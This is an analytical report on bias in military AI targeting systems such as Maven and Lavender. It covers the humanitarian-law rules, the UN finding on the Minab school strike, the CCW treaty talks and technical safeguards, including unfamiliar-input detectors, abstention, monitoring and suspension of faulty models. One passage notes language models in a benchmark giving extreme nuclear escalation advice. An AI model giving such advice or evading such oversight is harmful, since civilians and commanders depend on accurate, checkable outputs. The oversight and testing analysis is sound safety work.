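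As a cheaper first step that would harm nobody, researchers could have experienced pilots and the software choose targets in recorded drone video, then compare their choices with what later turned out to be there. Ukraine has millions of labelled frames and could start soon, but the footage would need to show many civilians, and video from the front may not.

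## What the law requires and who answers for an error

International humanitarian law applies to each attack separately, so a low average error rate does not by itself make a weapon lawful. The law has no rule about bias, so SIPRI's August 2025 report examines how a biased system could lead to breaches of three existing rules, on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. These rules are customary law as well as treaty law, so they bind every party to an armed conflict. Much of the analysis relies on hypothetical cases that SIPRI put to 15 experts at a workshop in Stockholm, not on court rulings.

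### Distinction

Armed forces may direct attacks only at military objects, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. A classifier that mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher can therefore lead to an unlawful attack.

Experts disagree about how specific the criteria for identifying a target must be. Some told SIPRI that very general criteria cannot replace an assessment of the individual person or object. Others say the law gives armies broad discretion. In a Red Cross blog post summarising the report, SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. SIPRI concludes that an army exceeds its discretion if it uses an unreasonable criterion that leads to systematic errors it could have foreseen.

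The law sets no minimum precision. In the first launcher example, about two flags in three were false, but analysts could still lawfully use them as leads to check. Using an autonomous weapon that attacked every flagged vehicle would be very hard to defend legally if its users knew how many flags were false.

Some targets are also easier to define than others. The workshop compared weapons that search for arms depots with weapons that search for temporary command centres. A depot is a military objective by nature, while a command centre in an ordinary house is one only by use. To identify the command centre, the software has to interpret how people behave around the house, and it might mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity.

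Distinction also protects soldiers who surrender. In another workshop case, developers had trained an anti-personnel weapon to hold fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that signs of surrender vary between cultures. Surrender is also rare, so few datasets contain enough examples of it. The participants broadly agreed that a weapon unable to recognise local signs of surrender could not lawfully attack people.

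### Proportionality

An attack on a real launcher is still unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Bias affects this judgment when it causes the system to miss civilians, because the expected harm then looks smaller than it is.

SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. Suppose a system detects 95% of people without a disability but only half of those with one. Among 100 civilians, the same software would miss about 12 at the peacetime share and 18 or 19 at the wartime share. A system that estimates civilian presence from phone activity could make a larger error, since it might treat a district with few phones as nearly empty.

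An undercount does not automatically make the attack unlawful. The rule depends on the harm a commander could reasonably expect at the time, and a commander with a wrong estimate may have had no reason to doubt it.

### Why precautions matter most

Under the rule on precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must take constant care to spare civilians. SIPRI stresses this rule because a breach does not require intent, and negligence may be enough. If users act on a flawed recommendation without considering that it might be biased or checking further, SIPRI treats that as a breach of the rule on precautions rather than the rule on distinction.

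Suppose a unit takes the launcher classifier from the desert to a snowy region. If the dataset's records show that every picture came from one desert, the commander could learn of the bias before the first flight, and one who never asked for the records cannot easily claim not to have known. After 10 of the first 20 flags turn out to be wrong, the unit actually knows about the problem. From then on, it would probably breach the rule by approving flags without a further check, unless no such check was feasible, which depends largely on the time available.

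SIPRI also argues that the duty to take precautions may begin when developers design the system, so careless data selection, such as using only Western media reports, could breach it. This is the least certain part of the analysis, because the duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, and a contractor who labelled pictures five years earlier did neither. States also dispute what due diligence requires. But if the argument is right, armies have a legal duty to reduce bias, as Bruun and Bo suggest.

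Another rule comes close to mentioning bias by prohibiting "adverse distinction", meaning worse treatment on grounds such as race, religion or sex without an objective and reasonable justification. The rule clearly protects prisoners and others in an army's power, but it is unclear whether it also covers targeting. If it does, software that systematically fails to detect members of a minority near planned strikes could be unlawful for that reason alone.

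### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The strike on the school in Minab raises the question of whether the duty to verify targets was met, although the known fault was an old target record, not a biased model. In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime "by launching indiscriminate attacks", according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News report reprinted by Global Issues. The finding covers the Minab strike and another on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd.

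The Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022, and its members are independent experts, not UN staff. They counted at least 178 civilians killed in the two strikes, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Subtracting the 22 deaths in Lamerd leaves 156 for Minab, which matches the local prosecutor's final count.

News reports describe the American state of mind differently. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had hit it by accident. Intentionally targeting the building does not by itself imply knowing that it was a school. The passage Anzalone quotes from the mission's report names the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Ynet's *UN says US strikes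 in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says investigators found that American forces had acted recklessly.

Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk. Commanders reportedly ignored alerts about outdated intelligence, which would fit that description, although it is not clear that the mission relied on those alerts. The mission also called the school "clearly identifiable", which matters for the duty to verify because it suggests that a feasible check would have revealed the mistake. The same criticism would not apply to an analyst whose picture of a covered milk tanker really did look like a launcher, so a hidden flaw in a model would be a harder case than Minab.

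"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The UN mission urged the United States to pay full compensation, but it cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes.

### Legal review before use

States can look for legal problems before they field a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could approve the launcher classifier for deserts and forbid its use in snow.

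More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and Britain, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. Article 36 therefore does not bind the United States, which uses Maven most, though the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. A state that decides it does not could field a system like Lavender without a weapons review.

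SIPRI sees weapons reviews as a chance to check whether the training data represents the intended place of use and to test whether error rates differ between groups. But a lawyer can judge only the evidence that testers supply, so the legal review will miss any problem that the technical tests miss. Each state also reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result.

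Unlike a rifle, a model can change after it passes a review, and retraining may make it fail in new ways. The drafters of Article 36 did not have to consider this problem in 1977, and the article does not mention software updates. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advised states to also review weapons they modify after approval. That advice makes sense for a new engine or warhead, but it does not specify which changes to a model are large enough to require another review.

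With a 90-day update cycle, a legal review that takes six months will always be behind. If reviewers ignore updates, their approval may soon apply to a model no longer in use. A workable compromise is to approve a model on conditions, such as a list of permitted target types and minimum scores in each environment, and to start a new review when an update breaks one of them. A model that keeps learning in the field would be harder to review this way, because there is no fixed version to test.

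### Who answers when nobody knew

Suppose a missile destroys a milk tanker because the model has learned to treat covered loads as launch tubes. Who is responsible depends largely on who knew, or should have known, about the flaw:

| What people knew | Breach of precautions | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could reasonably have known | Probably none | None |
| The developer knew, but the army never asked | Quite possibly, by the army | Unlikely |
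| The commander knew of the flaw and skipped a feasible check | Yes | Possible, if recklessness is enough |
| The commander knew that the vehicle was a milk tanker | Yes, and also of distinction | Likely |

The table applies SIPRI's reasoning to an invented case, and a court could disagree, especially about the middle rows.

Commanders are the obvious people to hold responsible for an error, but war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Some courts have accepted recklessness. Commanders can also be liable for crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing, but this doctrine does not easily cover a faulty model, because software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

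Developers may know the most about a flaw, but they are far removed from the attack. Prosecutors would have to show that a programmer who chose desert pictures knew this would contribute to a crime. Families could try to sue the company, but American law protects military contractors from many such claims, especially if they built what the government specified. Contracts can also leave responsibility for the data with the customer, which is how Palantir described its position after Minab.

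States are easier to hold responsible in principle, because a state answers for what its armed forces do even if nobody identifies a guilty individual. The passage quoted from the UN mission's report names the United States, not an officer or a company. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and the CIA dismissed one officer. But international law generally requires a breach before a state owes compensation. If the army took every feasible precaution and the flaw was unforeseeable, the tanker driver's family may have no legal claim.

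Human Rights Watch and others call this an accountability gap. The gap existed before AI, since the law has never punished every reasonable mistake in war. AI can widen it by dividing the relevant knowledge among the supplier, the developer and the commander. Each may have acted reasonably on what they knew, even though anyone with all the facts would have foreseen the error.

Once an army discovers a flaw, it can foresee further errors. In an earlier example, an army discovered a fault after ten wrong attacks and then made about 300 more while waiting for the next update. The law might excuse the first ten, but excusing the rest would be much harder. Investigations therefore matter legally as well as technically, because an army that never examines its strikes can keep claiming that it did not know about a flaw. Whether a court would accept that claim depends on how strictly it reads the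 duty of constant care.

### Bias in the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. In March 2024, Austria and several other states submitted a working paper on bias. Ireland wanted a future agreement to include positive obligations to address bias. Britain has raised the risk of discriminatory outcomes from skewed data. According to SIPRI, as of August 2025 the documents adopted at the meetings included none of these points.

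No state could fully comply with a duty to prevent bias, because no AI system is entirely free of it. A duty to reduce bias might be too easy to meet, since removing one small skew would count. A useful clause would therefore have to specify which errors to measure and in what conditions.

The draft that negotiators had in July 2026 deals with some of this indirectly. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes its main provisions but never mentions bias. The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, and testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". A state that had tested its launcher classifier only in the desert would probably not meet the testing requirement.

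The ICRC wants to restore a provision that negotiators had removed from the draft, which restricted these weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the risk of allowing other targets, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The provision would have ruled out an autonomous search for propane tanks like the one reported in Zaporizhzhia. The ICRC also wants the draft to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Both changes would reduce the harm from bias without requiring anyone to measure it, because software would not be used for the judgments where bias is most likely.

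### The November 2026 review conference

The talks reached a deadline at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The CCW decides by consensus among its 128 parties, so opposition from states including the United States and Russia was enough to block the mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

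The parties instead gave their group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

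Support for a treaty is broad, but less firm than Stop Killer Robots suggests in its title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the campaign's 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty.

Some campaigners have given up on the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same weakness.

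### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. SIPRI's analysis partly supports the Russian position, though it wants states to clarify the law. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to any technology, and a negligent failure to check a biased model can already breach them. A government willing to ignore those rules might also ignore a new treaty.

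Most governments at the conference took the opposite view, that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, when, or where. That makes it hard for a commander to make the assessments that existing law requires before an attack.

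The case for new rules is stronger, mainly because the existing ones depend on words such as "feasible" and "foreseeable". To apply them to a biased model, investigators have to work out what an army knew, usually from classified files and after people have died. A ban on certain types of target can be simpler to check. If investigators recover a drone and find "person" on its list of targets, they don't have to prove that anyone was negligent. The draft's testing duties would be harder to enforce, because a state could keep its test results secret.

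Even a strong treaty of this kind would leave out much of the problem, because the talks concern autonomous weapons and not decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender. For those systems, the main legal protection would still be the duty to verify each target, even when commanders expect hundreds of strikes a day.

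## Which safeguards reduce the risk and how well they work

Armies have a duty to verify each target, but they must work out how to do it. They can improve the data, the model or the way people use it, and each approach catches different errors. A current satellite picture could have prevented the Minab strike, but it would not correct a classifier that mistakes covered milk tankers for launchers. SIPRI concludes that limits on development and use can reduce the harm, though some bias will remain. Armies have published almost no measurements of how such safeguards perform in operation, so the evidence for them is mostly arithmetic and known failures that they would have caught.

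### Records of origin and verification

A dataset record is a short document listing where, when and from what height a sensor took the pictures, who labelled them and by what rule, and which conditions are missing. For the launcher pictures, the most useful entry would be "one desert, no snow", because a commander could then predict the failure before the first winter flight. The record's author cannot warn of a shortcut they never noticed, such as recognising launchers by the concrete pads under them.

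Developers have to write dataset records early, because nobody can reconstruct details such as camera angle once the file notes are gone. More generally, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission that the Dutch government set up, calls for building in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage of development.

Operational data needs similar records. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and uses many more now, according to CSIS. If describing each source took a week, one person would need about three and a half years to describe the original 179. That labor would cost little compared with the system's contract ceiling, which the Pentagon has raised above $1 billion, as Harper reports. Suppliers who refuse to reveal where their footage came from are a bigger obstacle, but a buyer can make disclosure a condition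 of the contract.

The most important entry in a target record is the date when somebody last compared it with evidence from outside the file. A "last reviewed" date is not enough, because staff revalidated the Minab building several times and such a date would have looked reassuringly recent. The record should also identify the picture the reviewer examined and when it was taken. An old date should have a consequence, such as blocking the target until somebody checks it, because commanders at Minab reportedly ignored alerts that only warned of old intelligence.

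### Comparing targets with public maps

Some targeting experts propose automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports. The software would look up a target's coordinates on public maps and compare the result with the military record. It would also compare an old satellite picture with a recent one. If the record listed a naval facility where the map showed a school, the software would alert a person. Armies would need to download the maps in advance, since live searches could reveal their targets.

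This check would very probably have caught the Minab error. The school had a website, and commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed its bright walls and football pitch, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. The military also had the technology to compare pictures, but according to Albergotti, reviewers request that comparison only after they notice an anomaly. If the comparison were run on every target, it would not depend on a reviewer first noticing something wrong.

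A specific alert is also harder to dismiss than a general one. In the earlier example, 14 of the 1,000 target records were for sites that had become civilian. Suppose the automatic check finds 12 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 986, or 49 sites. About one alert in five would then be correct, compared with one in 71 if every old record triggered an alert.

Comparing maps works best for buildings in well-mapped places and does not help with a truck beside a road. A map may leave out a school, and an enemy could label a barracks as one. Maven's own map can also miss schools. It outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, but a school that is not on the no-strike list gets no outline.

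### What has changed since Minab

By September 2026, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which retells a Bloomberg report. Other measures were still plans or unfinished projects:

| Measure | Last reported status |
|---|---|
| Maven re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies | Added to the software |
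| Maven helps analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use | Added to the software |
| More open-source intelligence on civilian activity near targets | Added to the targeting process |
| Stricter review and updating of planned targets before a strike | Introduced |
| MARS, the replacement for the old target database | Years behind schedule |
| Partial restoration of the programme to reduce civilian harm | Under consideration in August 2026 |

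None of these reports gives results, such as how many records Maven has flagged, how many of those were wrong, or how many targets Central Command then removed. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon has announced an initiative for AI agents, but a promise of more software doesn't show how well the existing checks work. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's new focus on civilian protection, but a sales pitch is not evidence that the changes work.

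The changes address the right failure, but The Yeshiva World reports that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. A flag that stays inside Maven could therefore be lost, as the analyst's 2019 note about Minab was. Someone still has to enter the correction in those databases, and the Pentagon should measure how long that takes.

Testing the new checks would be fairly easy and would harm nobody. Testers could copy a target list, replace 100 current records with outdated ones for sites whose true use they know, and count how many of them Maven flags. They should also count the false alarms, because analysts will start to ignore a tool that flags too many accurate records.

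### How a model can detect an unfamiliar picture

Better records cannot help a classifier that receives a kind of picture it has never seen. Since its confidence score may stay high, developers need a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. A common method measures how far a new picture is from the training pictures:

1. The developer runs the training pictures through the network and saves the numbers, called features, that the network computes just before it chooses a category.
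2. For each category, the developer calculates the average of every feature and its standard deviation, which measures the usual spread.
3. The detector computes the same features for each new picture and measures their distance from the averages, in standard deviations.
4. If the distance to every category exceeds a limit, the system withholds its answer. This is called abstention.

With two unrelated features, the distance is

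*d* = √[((*x*₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((*x*₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)²]

where *x* is the new picture's feature, μ the category's average and σ its standard deviation. Suppose desert launchers average 10 on the first feature and 4 on the second, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A truck in snow has the values 13 and 8. It is three standard deviations away on the first feature and two on the second, so *d* is √(9 + 4), or 3.6. If the features follow bell curves, 95% of the desert launchers lie within 2.45. The detector therefore treats the snowy truck as unfamiliar, assuming that it is also far from the other categories. Real networks have hundreds of features, many of them correlated, but the principle is the same.

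The method can detect snow, a new sensor or an unusual camera angle, but is much less likely to detect a shortcut in familiar surroundings. A covered milk tanker on desert sand may have the values 10.5 and 4, only half a standard deviation from the average launcher, because the network computes the same misleading features for both.

A detector might also have missed the errors in Shaya's steep-angle test, because steep pictures of other vehicles were common in training.

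Researchers often set a detector to accept 95% of familiar pictures and then report how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. No such figure is public for Maven or for the autonomous drones in Ukraine. Results from everyday photographs would be a poor substitute, because telling a cat from a car is much easier than noticing that a truck's load is unusual. Buyers should ask for this error rate measured on images from their own sensors that show the changes they expect.

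### What abstention costs

A stricter detector prevents more false alarms but also withholds more real targets. Suppose 80% of the 10,000 vehicles in the launcher example are on familiar ground and 20% are in snow, and 1% of the vehicles in each place are launchers. On familiar ground, the classifier finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. In snow, it finds 50% and wrongly flags 20%. A moderate detector withholds 5% of the familiar pictures and 70% of the snowy ones, while a strict one withholds 20% and 95%.

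| Detector | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Precision | Pictures withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 554 | 13% | 0 |
| Moderate | 71 | 269 | 21% | 1,800 |
| Strict | 58 | 147 | 28% | 3,500 |

The moderate setting halves the false alarms but loses 11 correct flags. Of the 29 launchers it does not flag, 18 are in the withheld pictures, where a person could still find them. Checking those pictures at a minute each would take 30 hours. If nobody has the time, those 18 launchers are missed. The strict setting prevents another 122 false alarms but loses 13 more correct flags and adds 1,700 pictures to check.

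When an autonomous weapon's software abstains from classifying an object, the weapon should treat the object as a non-target and not attack. But if software that looks for civilians near a planned strike cannot recognise a shape in a courtyard, the planners should assume that the shape may be a person.

Language models can also abstain, for example by withholding advice unless several answers agree. Under a rule requiring five matching answers, the models in the 2026 nuclear benchmark would have given no advice on 57% of the escalation prompts. The rule would still let through extreme advice that a model gives consistently.

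### Tests split by terrain, season and group

Developers can find many weaknesses before release by reporting separate scores for each kind of terrain, season and target. Frames from the same flight are nearly identical, so they have to stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. Holding out an entire region or winter for testing is better still. The performance of Shaya's networks collapsed in new scenes, which is the best evidence that such tests find weaknesses ordinary tests miss.

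The number of trials needed grows quickly. Four kinds of terrain, four seasons and three levels of camouflage make 48 combinations. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes at least 300 independent, error-free trials per combination, or 14,400 in total. Testers may have to start with the combinations they expect in the next deployment.

Testers also need to be careful with the worst score, because it may be due to chance. If the true failure rate is 2% everywhere, each group of 300 pictures will contain six failures on average, but at least one of 48 groups will probably contain 12 or more. The testers should repeat the test on that group with new pictures before they blame the terrain.

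Testing a system on separate parts of one dataset cannot expose an error that runs through the whole dataset. If every labeller counted burnt-out tanks as working ones, each part would contain that mistake and the scores would not reveal it. The remedy is a second dataset, collected with a different sensor and labelled by different people. For a system that scores people, testers would need data on confirmed civilians whose work may make them look like members of an armed group, such as reporters and ambulance crews. An army could collect this data, but compiling civilians' phone records creates a separate danger.

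### Why balancing the data is not enough

Balancing gives each group or condition a fair share of the training data, which can remove a particular shortcut. For example, if half of the launchers and half of the other vehicles stand on sand, a model cannot use sand to tell them apart.

Balancing a dataset cannot correct wrong labels. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women would still teach a model to flag civil defence workers if the labellers had marked them as fighters. SIPRI notes that even datasets intended to be representative may reflect inequalities in society. Balance can also be superficial. A developer with 50 pictures of a rare launcher can copy each one 200 times to get 10,000, but the copies add no new views of the launcher.

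A balanced dataset also goes out of date. SIPRI describes data drift, where a long conflict changes how civilians move or how many people have disabilities, and the original data no longer matches reality. Balancing also distorts confidence scores. If launchers make up half of the training set but are rare in the field, the system's confidence scores for launchers will be too high unless someone corrects the scores.

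### Limits on target type, area and duration

Commanders can reduce harm even from undetected faults by limiting the area and duration of a weapon's search. Suppose autonomous drones search an area where 400 ordinary trucks pass in an hour, and their classifier wrongly selects 2% of them. With enough ammunition, the drones would wrongly attack eight trucks an hour. If the commander limits the search to a quarter of the area and ten minutes, about 17 trucks would pass, and the expected number of wrong attacks would fall to about 0.3.

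If the launchers are spread evenly, the number found will fall in the same proportion. Such limits therefore contain the damage but do not make each attack more accurate. Precision improves only if the commander chooses an area or time with fewer civilians relative to targets, such as a road closed to civilian traffic.

A limit on target type, such as allowing attacks only on tanks, can reduce the risk more, because civilians rarely drive tanks but often drive trucks. The army then can't use the weapon against trucks that carry missiles. No field trials of these limits have been published, but their effect on the number of possible errors can be calculated.

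### Review by people who did not build the file

A second reviewer who reads the same record as the first adds little. It is better to give the reviewer the coordinates and recent pictures, hide the existing label, and ask what is there. Someone who saw the school's sports field at Minab without the word "military" beside it would have been much more likely to answer "a school". Research on automation bias also supports having people verify outputs independently.

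Spending half an hour reviewing each of 340 targets a day would take 170 hours, or 17 reviewers working ten-hour shifts. That is nearly as many people as the 20 in the 18th Airborne Corps' Maven targeting unit. The reviews would slow a campaign, but an army that cannot spare 17 people could strike fewer targets instead.

The Pentagon has instead cut back its work on preventing civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a 2022 strategy called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine that year, and that the Pentagon stopped developing a database of incidents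 in which American forces had harmed civilians. The remaining staff may not investigate Minab. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), the original report on the cuts, adds that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant may sort reports faster, but it does not provide independent review by a person with the authority to object.

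Officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. They were well informed, though some may have been defending their own work. When Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025, all of them wanted to keep the programme intact (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*). The commanders' view is more persuasive because they suffer the consequences of any delay.

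### Monitoring and withdrawing a model

Conditions change after a classifier is released, so someone has to keep counting its errors, separately for each environment. One rule might be to suspend the classifier in a new region if at least five of its first 20 flags there are wrong. If the true error rate were still 5%, this rule would needlessly suspend the classifier about once in 400 times. If the rate had risen to 50%, it would suspend the classifier more than 99% of the time.

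The rule works only if analysts can establish which flags were wrong. Until they can, the share of pictures that the detector marks as unfamiliar gives an earlier warning. A jump from 5% to 40% means something has changed, even if nobody yet knows whether the model still works. Monitors should also check a random sample of the pictures that the model did not flag, because otherwise they won't find the launchers it misses.

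Somebody must then have the authority to withdraw the faulty model from every unit. Withdrawing all of Maven would be very disruptive. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). But an army could switch off one classifier in one environment and keep the map, the messages and the other models. It would need a list of which units run which version, and an earlier version that it can restore. Restoring an old model is fast, but training a better one may be slow. A senior official said in Harper's report that the Pentagon is short of secure computing power and cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

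Hudson proposes that Congress make suspension compulsory. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary halt to the system's use in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. Hudson compares this to how some software companies stop releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed level. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI when concerns arise about its reliability or legality. Hudson notes that a defence bill in the House would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports targeting but would not require a pause.

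A pause does not have to wait for a long inquiry. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. But it was not obvious which system to suspend, because the known fault was in a database. Pausing strikes on buildings that had no recent outside check would have been more useful than switching off Maven.

The main risks are that an enemy could exploit the rule with false reports and that troops could lose a tool that protects them. Limiting the pause to comparable missions reduces both risks. For example, suspending a tool that proposes buildings to bomb need not affect one that detects incoming drones.

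### When accuracy serves an unlawful aim

These safeguards are mostly designed for an army that wants to avoid hitting civilians. If an army counts civil defence workers as members of an armed group, better software may help it find more of them.

Suppose an army wrongly includes 2,000 civil defence workers in its definition of a target. Its old model finds 60% of them, or 1,200, and also lists 3,000 other civilians by mistake. A better model finds 90% of the workers, or 1,800, and lists only 1,000 other civilians. The total number of civilians on the list falls from 4,200 to 2,800, but the number of civil defence workers rises by 600. The army counts only the other civilians as errors, so it records a two-thirds fall in false positives. Commanders might then use the improved score to justify longer lists or shorter reviews, which could cancel the benefit for other civilians.

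This is a good reason not to treat accuracy as proof of lawful use, but a weak reason to keep inaccurate software, which also endangers people outside the target definition. The remedy is to have independent lawyers and reviewers examine the definition before any model is trained, with the power to reject it. Accuracy can also help establish responsibility afterwards. If a weapon reliably hits what its owners programmed it to target, they will have difficulty blaming a malfunction, provided investigators can obtain the target definition.
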